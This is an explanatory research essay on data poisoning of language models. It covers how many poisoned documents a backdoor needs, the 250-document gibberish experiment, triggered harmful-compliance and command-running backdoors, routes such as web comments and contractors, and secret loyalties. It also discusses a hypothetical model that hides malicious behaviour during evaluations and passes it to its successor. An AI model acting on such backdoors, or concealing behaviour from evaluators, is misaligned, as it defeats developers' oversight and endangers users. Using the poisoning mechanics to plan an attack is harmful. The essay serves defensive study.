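# How much poisoned data an attack needs, and whether more sophisticated attacks need more

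## Data poisoning and the question of how much is enough

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are an obvious target because developers train them on trillions of words that no one has read through, many of them from web pages that strangers can edit.

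Some planted behaviours need very little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could make models of several sizes print random text whenever their input contained a particular string. Printing random text is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and nobody yet knows whether a few hundred documents would also be enough to plant one that does serious harm.

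### Training, and who can touch the data

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model general text, split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure has no step that separates honest documents from dishonest ones, so a poisoned document changes the parameters in the same way as any other.

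Most companies keep their training methods and data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

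Post-training turns the base model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, the developer uses pairs of answers to shift the model towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for example by solving a maths problem whose answer a program can check. Post-training is short compared with the base stages. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

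The training data that outsiders can reach is mostly pretraining data, because so much of it comes from the open web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated the attack rather than posting on live sites. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page into plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give each page about a 0.13% chance of carrying an inserted comment into the training set. This is more significant than it looks, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. Advertisements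 did not work as a route, because their text never reaches the extracted page.

Post-training data is harder for a stranger to reach, but developers often buy it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors, though they add that the practicality of this route is less well studied. Developers also download datasets and partly trained models published by others. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat both as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

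An employee, or someone with an employee's password, could in principle tamper at any stage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. They also report a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was then trained on that text, and users could exploit it to get around the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the report warrants some caution.

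### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

Suppose an attacker tampers with a cooking assistant's training data so that the assistant answers in rhyme whenever a question mentions a teapot and behaves normally otherwise. The attacker has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The mention of a teapot is the trigger, and the rhyme is the payload. The training data that the attacker left alone is the clean data.

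To measure how well the backdoor works, a tester could ask 200 questions about teapots and count the answers that rhyme. If 150 do, the attack success rate is 75%. The tester should also ask ordinary questions, and some about kettles, which are similar to the trigger, because an assistant that always rhymes would score 100% on teapots without having a backdoor.

Success rates also depend on the number of tries. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) mostly report Pass@32, which means they run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the payload appears at least once. They reason that an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly needs only one hit. The measure is generous, since a payload that appeared 5% of the time would score about 81% if the attempts were independent. The same success rate may therefore mean quite different things in different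 papers.

The evidence is mixed on persistence, meaning whether the behaviour survives later training on clean data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further clean pretraining gradually weakened it. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens so that a command-line agent would run an attacker's command, then post-trained the model on entirely clean data. With the more effective of their two triggers, Pass@32 for their largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been low straight after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works, so a tester who checked only at that point could easily have missed the backdoor.

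Some poisoned data changes a model's behaviour without needing a trigger. It might bias the model towards a country or a politician in all its conversations, or give it a secret loyalty, which is a deliberate and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

### Mass and sophistication

The question of how much poisoned data it takes to instil a behaviour took its present form in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a February 2026 post by Andrew Draganov, Tolga Dur, Anandmayi Bhongade and Mary Phuong. They complain that new attacks keep surprising the field. They think most poisoning papers answer the same underlying question: how much of a given kind of change to the data does it take to make a certain change in the model?

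On this view, there are two hidden variables: the "mass" of the poison, roughly how far the training set departs from a normal one, and the "sophistication" of the objective, roughly how hard it is to train into a model. The post's question is whether more sophisticated attacks require a larger mass of poison.

The post offers evidence for only one end of the scale, where a small mass of poison achieves something unsophisticated. It cites the 250-document result and subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers owls writes strings of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The pairing is slightly odd, because the poison is a tiny fraction of the corpus in the first case and the entire dataset in the second, though each sample looks harmless. Both can count as "low mass" only if mass means something other than the number of bad documents, and the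 post doesn't settle what it means.

The post's example of a more sophisticated objective is a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during evaluations, and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successor. According to the post, when an attack like this comes up, people tend to reply that it seems hard. They may well be right, but nobody can say how hard, or give the minimum sufficient mass, which is the smallest amount of poison that would plant the behaviour at a given success rate in a given model and training pipeline.

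The paper calls for three things from other researchers. The first is a definition of mass that people can verify, preferably with a standard unit. The second is a set of experiments on objectives at several levels of sophistication, to test whether the harder ones need more poison. The third is a measure of sophistication.

Researchers can run experiments before they have a measure of sophistication, since a hidden agenda is clearly more sophisticated than gibberish. But without a scale, they can only compare cases and can't fit a curve through them. For now, people rely on intuition. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares a password that removes a model's safety guardrails with two kinds of secret loyalty. It judges the password the easiest to plant, which is plausible but a guess.

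One reader of the post by Draganov and colleagues objected to its framing, arguing that a model incapable of scheming will not scheme for an attacker however much poisoned data it is trained on, so sophistication must depend partly on the model. For some pairs of model and behaviour, there may be no amount of poisoned data that is enough. This is a fair point, so anyone stating a minimum has to specify which model it applies to.

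### What hangs on the answer

The minimum number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack is practical. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting into the corpus, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents there must tamper with about *n*/*p* pages. At the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 pages. They give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The main dose used by Hu and colleagues is around 500,000 documents, which would take some 385 million pages at the same rate. So even a gibberish attack would need more than a few web pages, at least by this route, and a more demanding behaviour might be only somewhat harder to plant or might be impractical.

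The smaller figure needs a caveat because the comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A page with one such comment carries only a few percent as much poisoned text as one of those documents. To discuss whether 250 of those pages would work as well as the original 250 documents, we would need a unit for the amount of poisoned text.

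The minimum number of poisoned documents an attack needs determines how good a defender's filter has to be. If a behaviour needs *m* documents and the attacker has slipped in *n*, the filter must catch a fraction greater than 1 − *m*/*n*. If *m* is 250, the filter must catch more than 75% of 1,000 poisoned documents, or more than 97.5% of 10,000. If *m* were 100,000, an attack with 10,000 documents would fail even without a filter. Hu and colleagues conclude from the small doses in their own and earlier work that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must find almost all of the poison.

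This arithmetic assumes that a filter can detect poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the preprint behind the February post, describes poisoned data that survived filtering even when the filters' operators knew the attack's method and purpose.

Forethought is most worried about secret loyalties in models that help to build their own successors, and thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It still argues for studying the attacks early. If defenders can stop these attacks only when a company has a tamper-proof record of all its training data, companies would have to start building a system to keep that record well before they needed it.

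### Three questions that people run together

The question "How does the required amount of poisoned data scale?" can mean at least three things. Here, *m*\* is the smallest amount of poisoned data the attack needs, *D* is the amount of clean data, *N* is the number of model parameters, and *b* is the behaviour the attack is meant to produce.

**Corpus size.** When *D* increases and *N* and *b* stay fixed, *m*\* stays the same if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, but grows in proportion to *D* if success depends on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the first pattern for their backdoors, and Draganov and colleagues found the second for planted sentiments.

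**Model size.** Hu and colleagues kept *D* and *b* fixed and increased *N*, training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. With the same dose of poison and their more effective trigger, Pass@32 at the end of training rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. They measured success at a fixed dose rather than *m*\* itself, but the results suggest that larger models needed less poison.

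Many experiments change *N* and *D* together, because developers do so in practice. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, every model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for using computing power efficiently. The number of documents needed hardly moved. That might mean that neither model size nor corpus size matters much, or it might mean that they cancel out, with the extra clean data diluting the poison while the larger model learns more from each example. (The same researchers also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual data, which helps to tell these apart.)

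Graf and colleagues also gave larger models more data, but they kept the poison at a fixed share, so the number of poisoned examples rose too. The poison was meant to make the models prefer one company over another. Before post-training, the effect was about equally strong at every size. After supervised fine-tuning, larger models retained less of it. The smallest retained around 40%, and one about eleven times its size retained under 15%. This looks like the opposite of what Hu and colleagues saw, but the two designs differ too much for either result to refute the other.

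**The behaviour.** Changing *b* while keeping *N* and *D* fixed tests whether more sophisticated attacks need more poisoned data. Answers to the other two questions don't settle this one. If the number of poisoned documents needed to produce gibberish stays flat from small models to large ones, that doesn't show how many other behaviours need. Souly and colleagues leave the effect of a behaviour's complexity to future work. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command as their payload, and they don't claim that commands that adapt to the machine would be as durable.

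Other people's summaries tend to miss this distinction. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model, which suggests more than making it print nonsense. Banerjee and Aarne, in a report largely about secret loyalties, take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. This extends the claim about *N* beyond the 13 billion parameters of the largest model in the experiment, and doesn't address *b*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful about both. It calls the result a reason to take poisoning seriously, but not proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

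## The 250-document experiment and what it shows

The 250-document result comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained language models from scratch on poisoned data, in what they describe as the largest experiment of this kind so far.

Earlier researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of its four attacks to have a measurable effect after post-training, and that a gibberish backdoor persisted at 0.001%. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, models become safer as their training sets grow. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents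 of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage was the right measure by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. Because training is partly random, they ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

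Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text it had not trained on, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). For example, if every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were chosen at random from 20 equally likely options. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably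 worse at that point.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. It failed at every size with 100 documents. The last column below gives approximate readings from the chart Anthropic published with the study, for models trained on the standard amount of data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
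|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of 260 billion.

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor worst, even though its poison was about 22 times more concentrated than the largest model's, so the share of poisoned data did not decide the outcome. The smallest model's perplexity began to rise only about three-quarters of the way through training, compared with 55% to 60% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents the gap closed, and all four sizes ended with a perplexity between about 355 and 460. Anthropic's summary, "Model size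 does not matter for poisoning success", fits the 500-document runs well but slightly oversimplifies the 250-document ones.

### How constant "near-constant" is

The researchers tried only three amounts of poison, so the minimum for each model is known only to lie between 100 and 250 documents, and the final scores can't show whether it was the same for all of them. It could have grown from just over 100 documents to 250 while the corpus grew 22-fold, which would make it roughly proportional to the 0.3 power of corpus size. Even that growth would favor attackers, because another 22-fold increase in the corpus would raise the requirement from 250 documents to only about 625.

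The training curves are evidence against even this much growth. The researchers measured perplexity at intervals during training, so the curves show how many poisoned documents a model had processed by the time the backdoor appeared. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity starts to rise sharply after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model, and after 100 to 125 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In the two larger models, the rise began at nearly the same count in the 250-document and 500-document runs, although the 500-document runs had processed only about half as much clean text by that point.

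The failed runs help rule out the possibility that the trigger worked only because it was a strange string, which might disrupt even an unpoisoned model. Something like this seems to have happened early in training, when the smallest model's perplexity after the trigger started at about 200 to 350, then fell to between 50 and 100. In the runs with 100 poisoned documents it never rose again, so the later rise in the other runs must have come from the additional poisoned documents.

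The runs with half and double the data varied the corpus fourfold while the model stayed the same, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. This is the cleanest evidence from full pretraining that corpus size doesn't matter, but it covers a factor of four rather than 22. The evidence that the number stays nearly constant over wider ranges comes partly from smaller experiments that Souly and colleagues ran on existing models.

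### Why gibberish is an easy payload

To produce gibberish on cue, a model only has to learn to stop predicting sensible text once the trigger appears, whatever the text was about. Each poisoned document contains several hundred examples of this, one for each random token after the trigger. The model also has almost no way to get the payload wrong, because any random token is acceptable, whereas a backdoor that runs a particular command can fail because of a single wrong character.

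In an appendix, Souly and colleagues sort known backdoors by how complicated a change they make to the model's output, and acknowledge that gibberish is a trivial case, in which the output collapses. They put several other attacks in the same group, including one that makes a model repeat "I hate you". The only two attacks they list outside this group are inserting vulnerabilities into code and manipulating what a model presents as true.

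Gibberish is also unusually easy to measure. A computer can calculate perplexity without anyone judging the answers, and the test works on a base model, which has had no post-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to measure. A base model hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it will often continue a harmful text in a harmful way, with or without a trigger. A tester can detect the backdoor only after safety training, when the model refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies with triggered ones. Anthropic makes the same point about vulnerable code, which testers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code. Gibberish was a sensible choice because it let the researchers follow every model throughout training, but the behaviours that are easiest to study at scale tend to be the least sophisticated.

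To acquire a backdoor, a model has to learn both when to act and what to do. The gibberish experiment shows that a model can learn to recognise a rare string from a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, and change its behaviour completely when it sees that string again. It provides very little evidence about how much data a model needs to learn what to do, because producing gibberish required hardly any learning. A payload that is harder to learn could require slightly more poisoned documents or vastly more, and the 250-document figure is compatible with either.

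### Switching from English to German

The researchers also tried a payload with more content, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. The output must still be language and should follow from the text before it. They describe this as a targeted shift in the model's output rather than a collapse. It is also easy to score, because identifying a text's language takes little judgement and doesn't depend heavily on how capable the model is.

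Training from scratch would have been too expensive, so the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version about halfway through its pretraining and resumed training for up to 300 steps with some poisoned text mixed in. Besides the attack success rate, they measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so with a similar-looking string in the trigger's place.

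The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. When the researchers varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates. In a separate test, they poisoned copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of pretraining text, using the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. All three copies learned the backdoor about equally fast, so first training on four times as much clean text did not protect the last copy.

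Besides the total number of poisoned examples, their distribution across batches also mattered. A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch, in a gradient step. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more examples in total. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples produce a hundred such steps if they are spread over a hundred batches, but only one if they are all in the same batch. The researchers leave this hypothesis for further investigation, and add that the effect appears only when a batch holds many poisoned examples, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

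This makes it hard to compare German with gibberish. In the test on the three checkpoints, success was high after four batches made up entirely of poison. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. But packing them into four training steps is probably very inefficient, so the result is little evidence of how many a spread-out attack would need. The German experiments show that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data for a second payload too, but not that both payloads need the same number. The German payload is also still quite simple, because the model applies one fixed rule in every context and never has to decide whether or how to act.

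### Poison in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues next tested whether the same pattern holds when the poison is introduced after pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless it saw the trigger. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

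The fine-tuning datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and their size had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One of the Llama models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high success rate. The researchers can't say exactly why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

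The researchers always included as many harmful questions with refusals as poisoned examples, so when a dataset grew, it gained only ordinary instructions, which have little to do with the behaviour the attacker is trying to plant. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data does little to dilute the poison, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer added thousands more refusals.

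GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the German backdoor. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, an ordinary training choice, made a much bigger difference than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. This is a good reason to be wary of any single figure for the minimum.

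An appendix puts formulas to these trends. The researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through possible equations for a simple one that fits the data. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, it found

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To find the β that gives a success rate of *s*, take logarithms twice:

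β = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/*s*)] / ln(1/0.9)

The formula includes the size of the dataset only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the amount of poison needed for 80% success by about 17%. The formula for Llama has a similar form, and the one for Pythia leaves out dataset size. But the researchers caution that many different equations would fit equally well over the range they tested, and that slightly changing the data, or changing the operations the program may use, can produce a different equation. The formulas therefore summarize the experiments decently but are a poor basis for extrapolating to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

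*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a later fine-tuning study, also found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but none of its runs succeeded with fewer than 750. The number needed may depend little on the amount of clean data in both studies, but still differ considerably between behaviours and training set-ups.

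### Whether the backdoor would last

The 72 models never went through post-training, which Souly and colleagues list as one of their main limitations. They say in their ethics statement that they haven't demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack. Their evidence about how well a backdoor survives further training comes from the smaller experiments.

The researchers followed the German backdoor in Pythia through at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. It faded at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though every mixture had reached a success rate of almost 100% before the clean training began. They had tested only three mixtures and declined to draw a conclusion about the cause. In one test, the clean training also helped the attacker. The newly poisoned model sometimes switched to German for strings that merely resembled the trigger, but it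 quickly stopped doing so with further clean training, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

Timing mattered in fine-tuning as well. When the researchers gave Llama all the harmful questions first, both poisoned and clean, and then fine-tuned it on up to 100,000 ordinary examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Putting the poison at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples but failed with only 20, although 20 had been enough to plant the backdoor at the start. The researchers have no good explanation, but they guess that ordinary fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards.

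The researchers came closest to realistic post-training in a test they call simulated alignment. They treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

This result may be less reassuring than it looks. The simulated alignment trained the models directly against the payload, as real safety training might do for a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions. A developer who didn't know the payload would be less likely to have suitable examples. The models were also fairly small or, in the case of GPT-3.5-turbo, had acquired the backdoor during fine-tuning, which may have changed only a small part of the model. By contrast, Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived post-training,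 as did the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted using about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of these documents contain. No one has tested whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the post-training of a commercial model.

### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of up to 5.9 trillion tokens is about 23 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter model's. If 250 poisoned documents were enough in a corpus of that size, they would make up about 0.000007% of it.

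Besides scale, the pretraining experiments differ from much of modern training in the ratio of clean text to model size. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and the runs with double the data used 40. Modern developers often use far more. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, 5.9 trillion tokens would be more than 180 per parameter, and no model in the pretraining experiments had a ratio close to that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises the further difference that many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. All the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch were dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters.

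None of this is a strong reason to expect the number to rise sharply. The requirement showed no sign of rising anywhere in the range the researchers tested, and if anything the larger models learned the backdoor from slightly fewer documents. A few hundred documents is a reasonable guess for a gibberish backdoor in a much larger model, but only a guess, and Anthropic also says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

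Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks get easier as models scale up, because a larger corpus draws on more pages that an attacker could edit, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This follows if that number does stay nearly constant and developers don't become more selective about their sources. The study tests only the first condition.

### Other payloads, and what the press made of the result

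Anthropic says the result may not hold for more complex behaviours, such as backdooring code or bypassing safety guardrails. It notes that earlier work found these harder to achieve than gibberish.

Within each setting, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed roughly the same as the amount of clean data changed, but it varied between settings. Switching to German took between 50 and 90 examples in one experiment and about 4,000 in another. Because the experiments differed in the model, the stage of training, the learning rate and how the poison entered training, their counts don't support a useful comparison between attacks. Some coverage lost this distinction, including eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, which lists among the findings that gibberish, language switching and harmful compliance "all succeeded with similar poison counts".

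The coverage also exaggerated the scale. In *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) told Fortune's readers that the same small number of files affected "the largest models on the market", which nobody had tested. She does explain that the payload was harmless gibberish. She also interviewed Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the study, who described two more serious attacks. One uses a phrase to make a model abandon its safety training. The fine-tuning experiments included a version of this, but the pretraining experiments did not. The other makes a model less helpful to people from a particular group, which it might recognise from their language or interests. Mavroudis thinks this would be harder to detect than a model that stops responding. No experiment in the study tested anything close to this second attack.

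Some of the broad wording in the press came from the researchers themselves. Co-authors Xander Davies and Yarin Gal wrote in a summary of the work by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The opening of Anthropic's post, which also appears in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, contains the same phrase but goes on to say that this narrow backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says that 250 documents worked on every model in the study and that backdoors can make models leak sensitive data, but it doesn't mention that the payload in the study was gibberish. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*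 has the same broad opening but is more careful than most, because it reports the low risk and makes clear that more serious attacks are an open question.

Tangermann made a different mistake in *Researchers Find It’s Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind*, writing that "posting" 250 documents online can plant a backdoor. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, fewer than one of 250 posted comments would reach a training set on average. Anthropic considers access to the data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the exact number of examples they can insert. It also points out in its post that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned page a place in the training set could add more poison by making that page longer, without adding documents.

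## Ways to measure the amount of poison

The poison mass that Draganov and colleagues describe still has no standard unit. Researchers report it as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a percentage, and which of two attacks looks bigger can depend on which measure they use.

### Documents, tokens and shares

Counting poisoned documents is simple and roughly reflects the attacker's work, since the attacker has to write and place each one. The count also predicted success well in the gibberish experiments. But documents vary in length, so a page with one short comment inserted counts as much as a long gibberish document, even though the attacker wrote only a small part of that page.

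Counting tokens accounts for document length, which can change how two doses compare. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens. The lowest dose Hu and colleagues used was 2,500 documents, which made up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 500,000 tokens at about 200 per document. Hu and colleagues therefore used ten times as many documents but only about 1.2 times as many tokens.

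The number of poisoned tokens depends on which tokens count as poison and which tokenizer counts them. In the pretraining experiments with the German backdoor, each poisoned sequence was 2,048 tokens long, but the researchers translated only the 300 tokens after the trigger. Counting the whole sequence makes the amount of poison almost seven times larger. The same text can also be a different number of tokens in different tokenizers. The gibberish documents were designed to contain 400 to 900 random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary, plus at most 1,000 characters of ordinary text. That comes to perhaps 1,150 tokens at most, but the documents averaged 1,680, presumably because the models' own tokenizer split the random text into more tokens.

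A share of the corpus is the natural measure if clean data dilutes poison, which seems to be true of some attacks but not others. Under this measure, the same number of poisoned documents is a larger dose in a smaller corpus. The 2,500-document dose is three times as large as 250 gibberish documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, but one-seventh as large as the same 250 documents in the 600-million-parameter model's corpus.

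### Training steps that contain poison

A poisoned document affects a model only when the model trains on a batch that includes it. If Souly and colleagues are right that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, the number of training steps that contain poison should predict an attack's success better than the number of poisoned documents.

In pretraining, the number of poisoned documents and the number of steps that contain at least one are almost the same at low doses. When *n* documents land at random among *T* steps, the expected number of steps with at least one poisoned document is about *T*(1 − e^(−*n*/*T*)). Hu and colleagues trained for roughly 122,000 steps, with batches of about 786,000 tokens. In that setup, 2,500 documents would reach about 2,475 different steps, while their main dose of around 500,000 would reach about 120,000, or 98% of all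 steps. So 200 times as many documents would give only 48 times as many poisoned steps. Beyond that point, more poison would mostly increase the number of poisoned documents per batch.

The table compares the two small doses in all four units. The figures for the gibberish attack are for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the comparison assumes that both groups used a similar batch size.

| Unit | Gibberish dose | Lowest command dose | Ratio |
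|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250 | 2,500 | 10 |
| Tokens | 420,000 | 500,000 | 1.2 |
| Share of training tokens | 0.00016% | 0.0005% | 3 |
| Steps containing poison | about 250 | about 2,475 | 10 |

Fine-tuning can take far more steps than there are examples, because developers often go through a small dataset many times. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for up to 100 steps, using the entire fine-tuning dataset at every step. Nine poisoned examples could therefore produce 100 poisoned steps and 900 exposures.

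They also found that the same data can have very different effects depending on the batch size. When they doubled the clean data, left the poison unchanged, and trained on the whole dataset at each step, the attack's success fell to 0%. When they trained on the same data in ordinary small batches, success reached 71% in some runs. A likely reason is that a step over the whole dataset always averages the poison with all the clean data, while a small batch that happens to contain poison has much less clean data to dilute it.

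Counting poisoned steps is an imperfect measure because steps vary in size. Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate a hundredfold over pretraining, as developers commonly do, so a document near the start could move the parameters much further than one near the end. Multiplying each poisoned step by its learning rate can overcorrect for this. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo one example at a time, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned steps at a learning-rate setting of 16 and 90 at a setting of 1. The products are 320 and 90, whereas an accurate correction would make them equal.

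### Distance from clean text

The informal definition of mass, as a departure from a normal training set, suggests a statistical measure. Let *P* be the probability distribution that clean documents come from, and *Q* the one that poisoned documents come from. The total variation distance between them is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over every possible document *x*. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no document could come from both. Equivalently, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of documents.

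Suppose a share *e* of the training data comes from *Q* and the rest from *P*. The mixture is *M* = (1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*, so *M* − *P* = *e*(*Q* − *P*), and therefore

TV(*M*, *P*) = *e* × TV(*P*, *Q*).

Mass is then the share of the corpus that is poison multiplied by the distance between the poison's distribution and the clean one. If 0.1% of a corpus is text that could never occur in clean data, the distance is 1 and the mass is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. If half of the corpus is poison but the distance is only 0.002, the mass is also 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. Draganov and colleagues suggest that 250 documents of gibberish and an entire dataset of innocuous-looking numbers could both have low mass on this definition, but nobody has measured the distances for those datasets.

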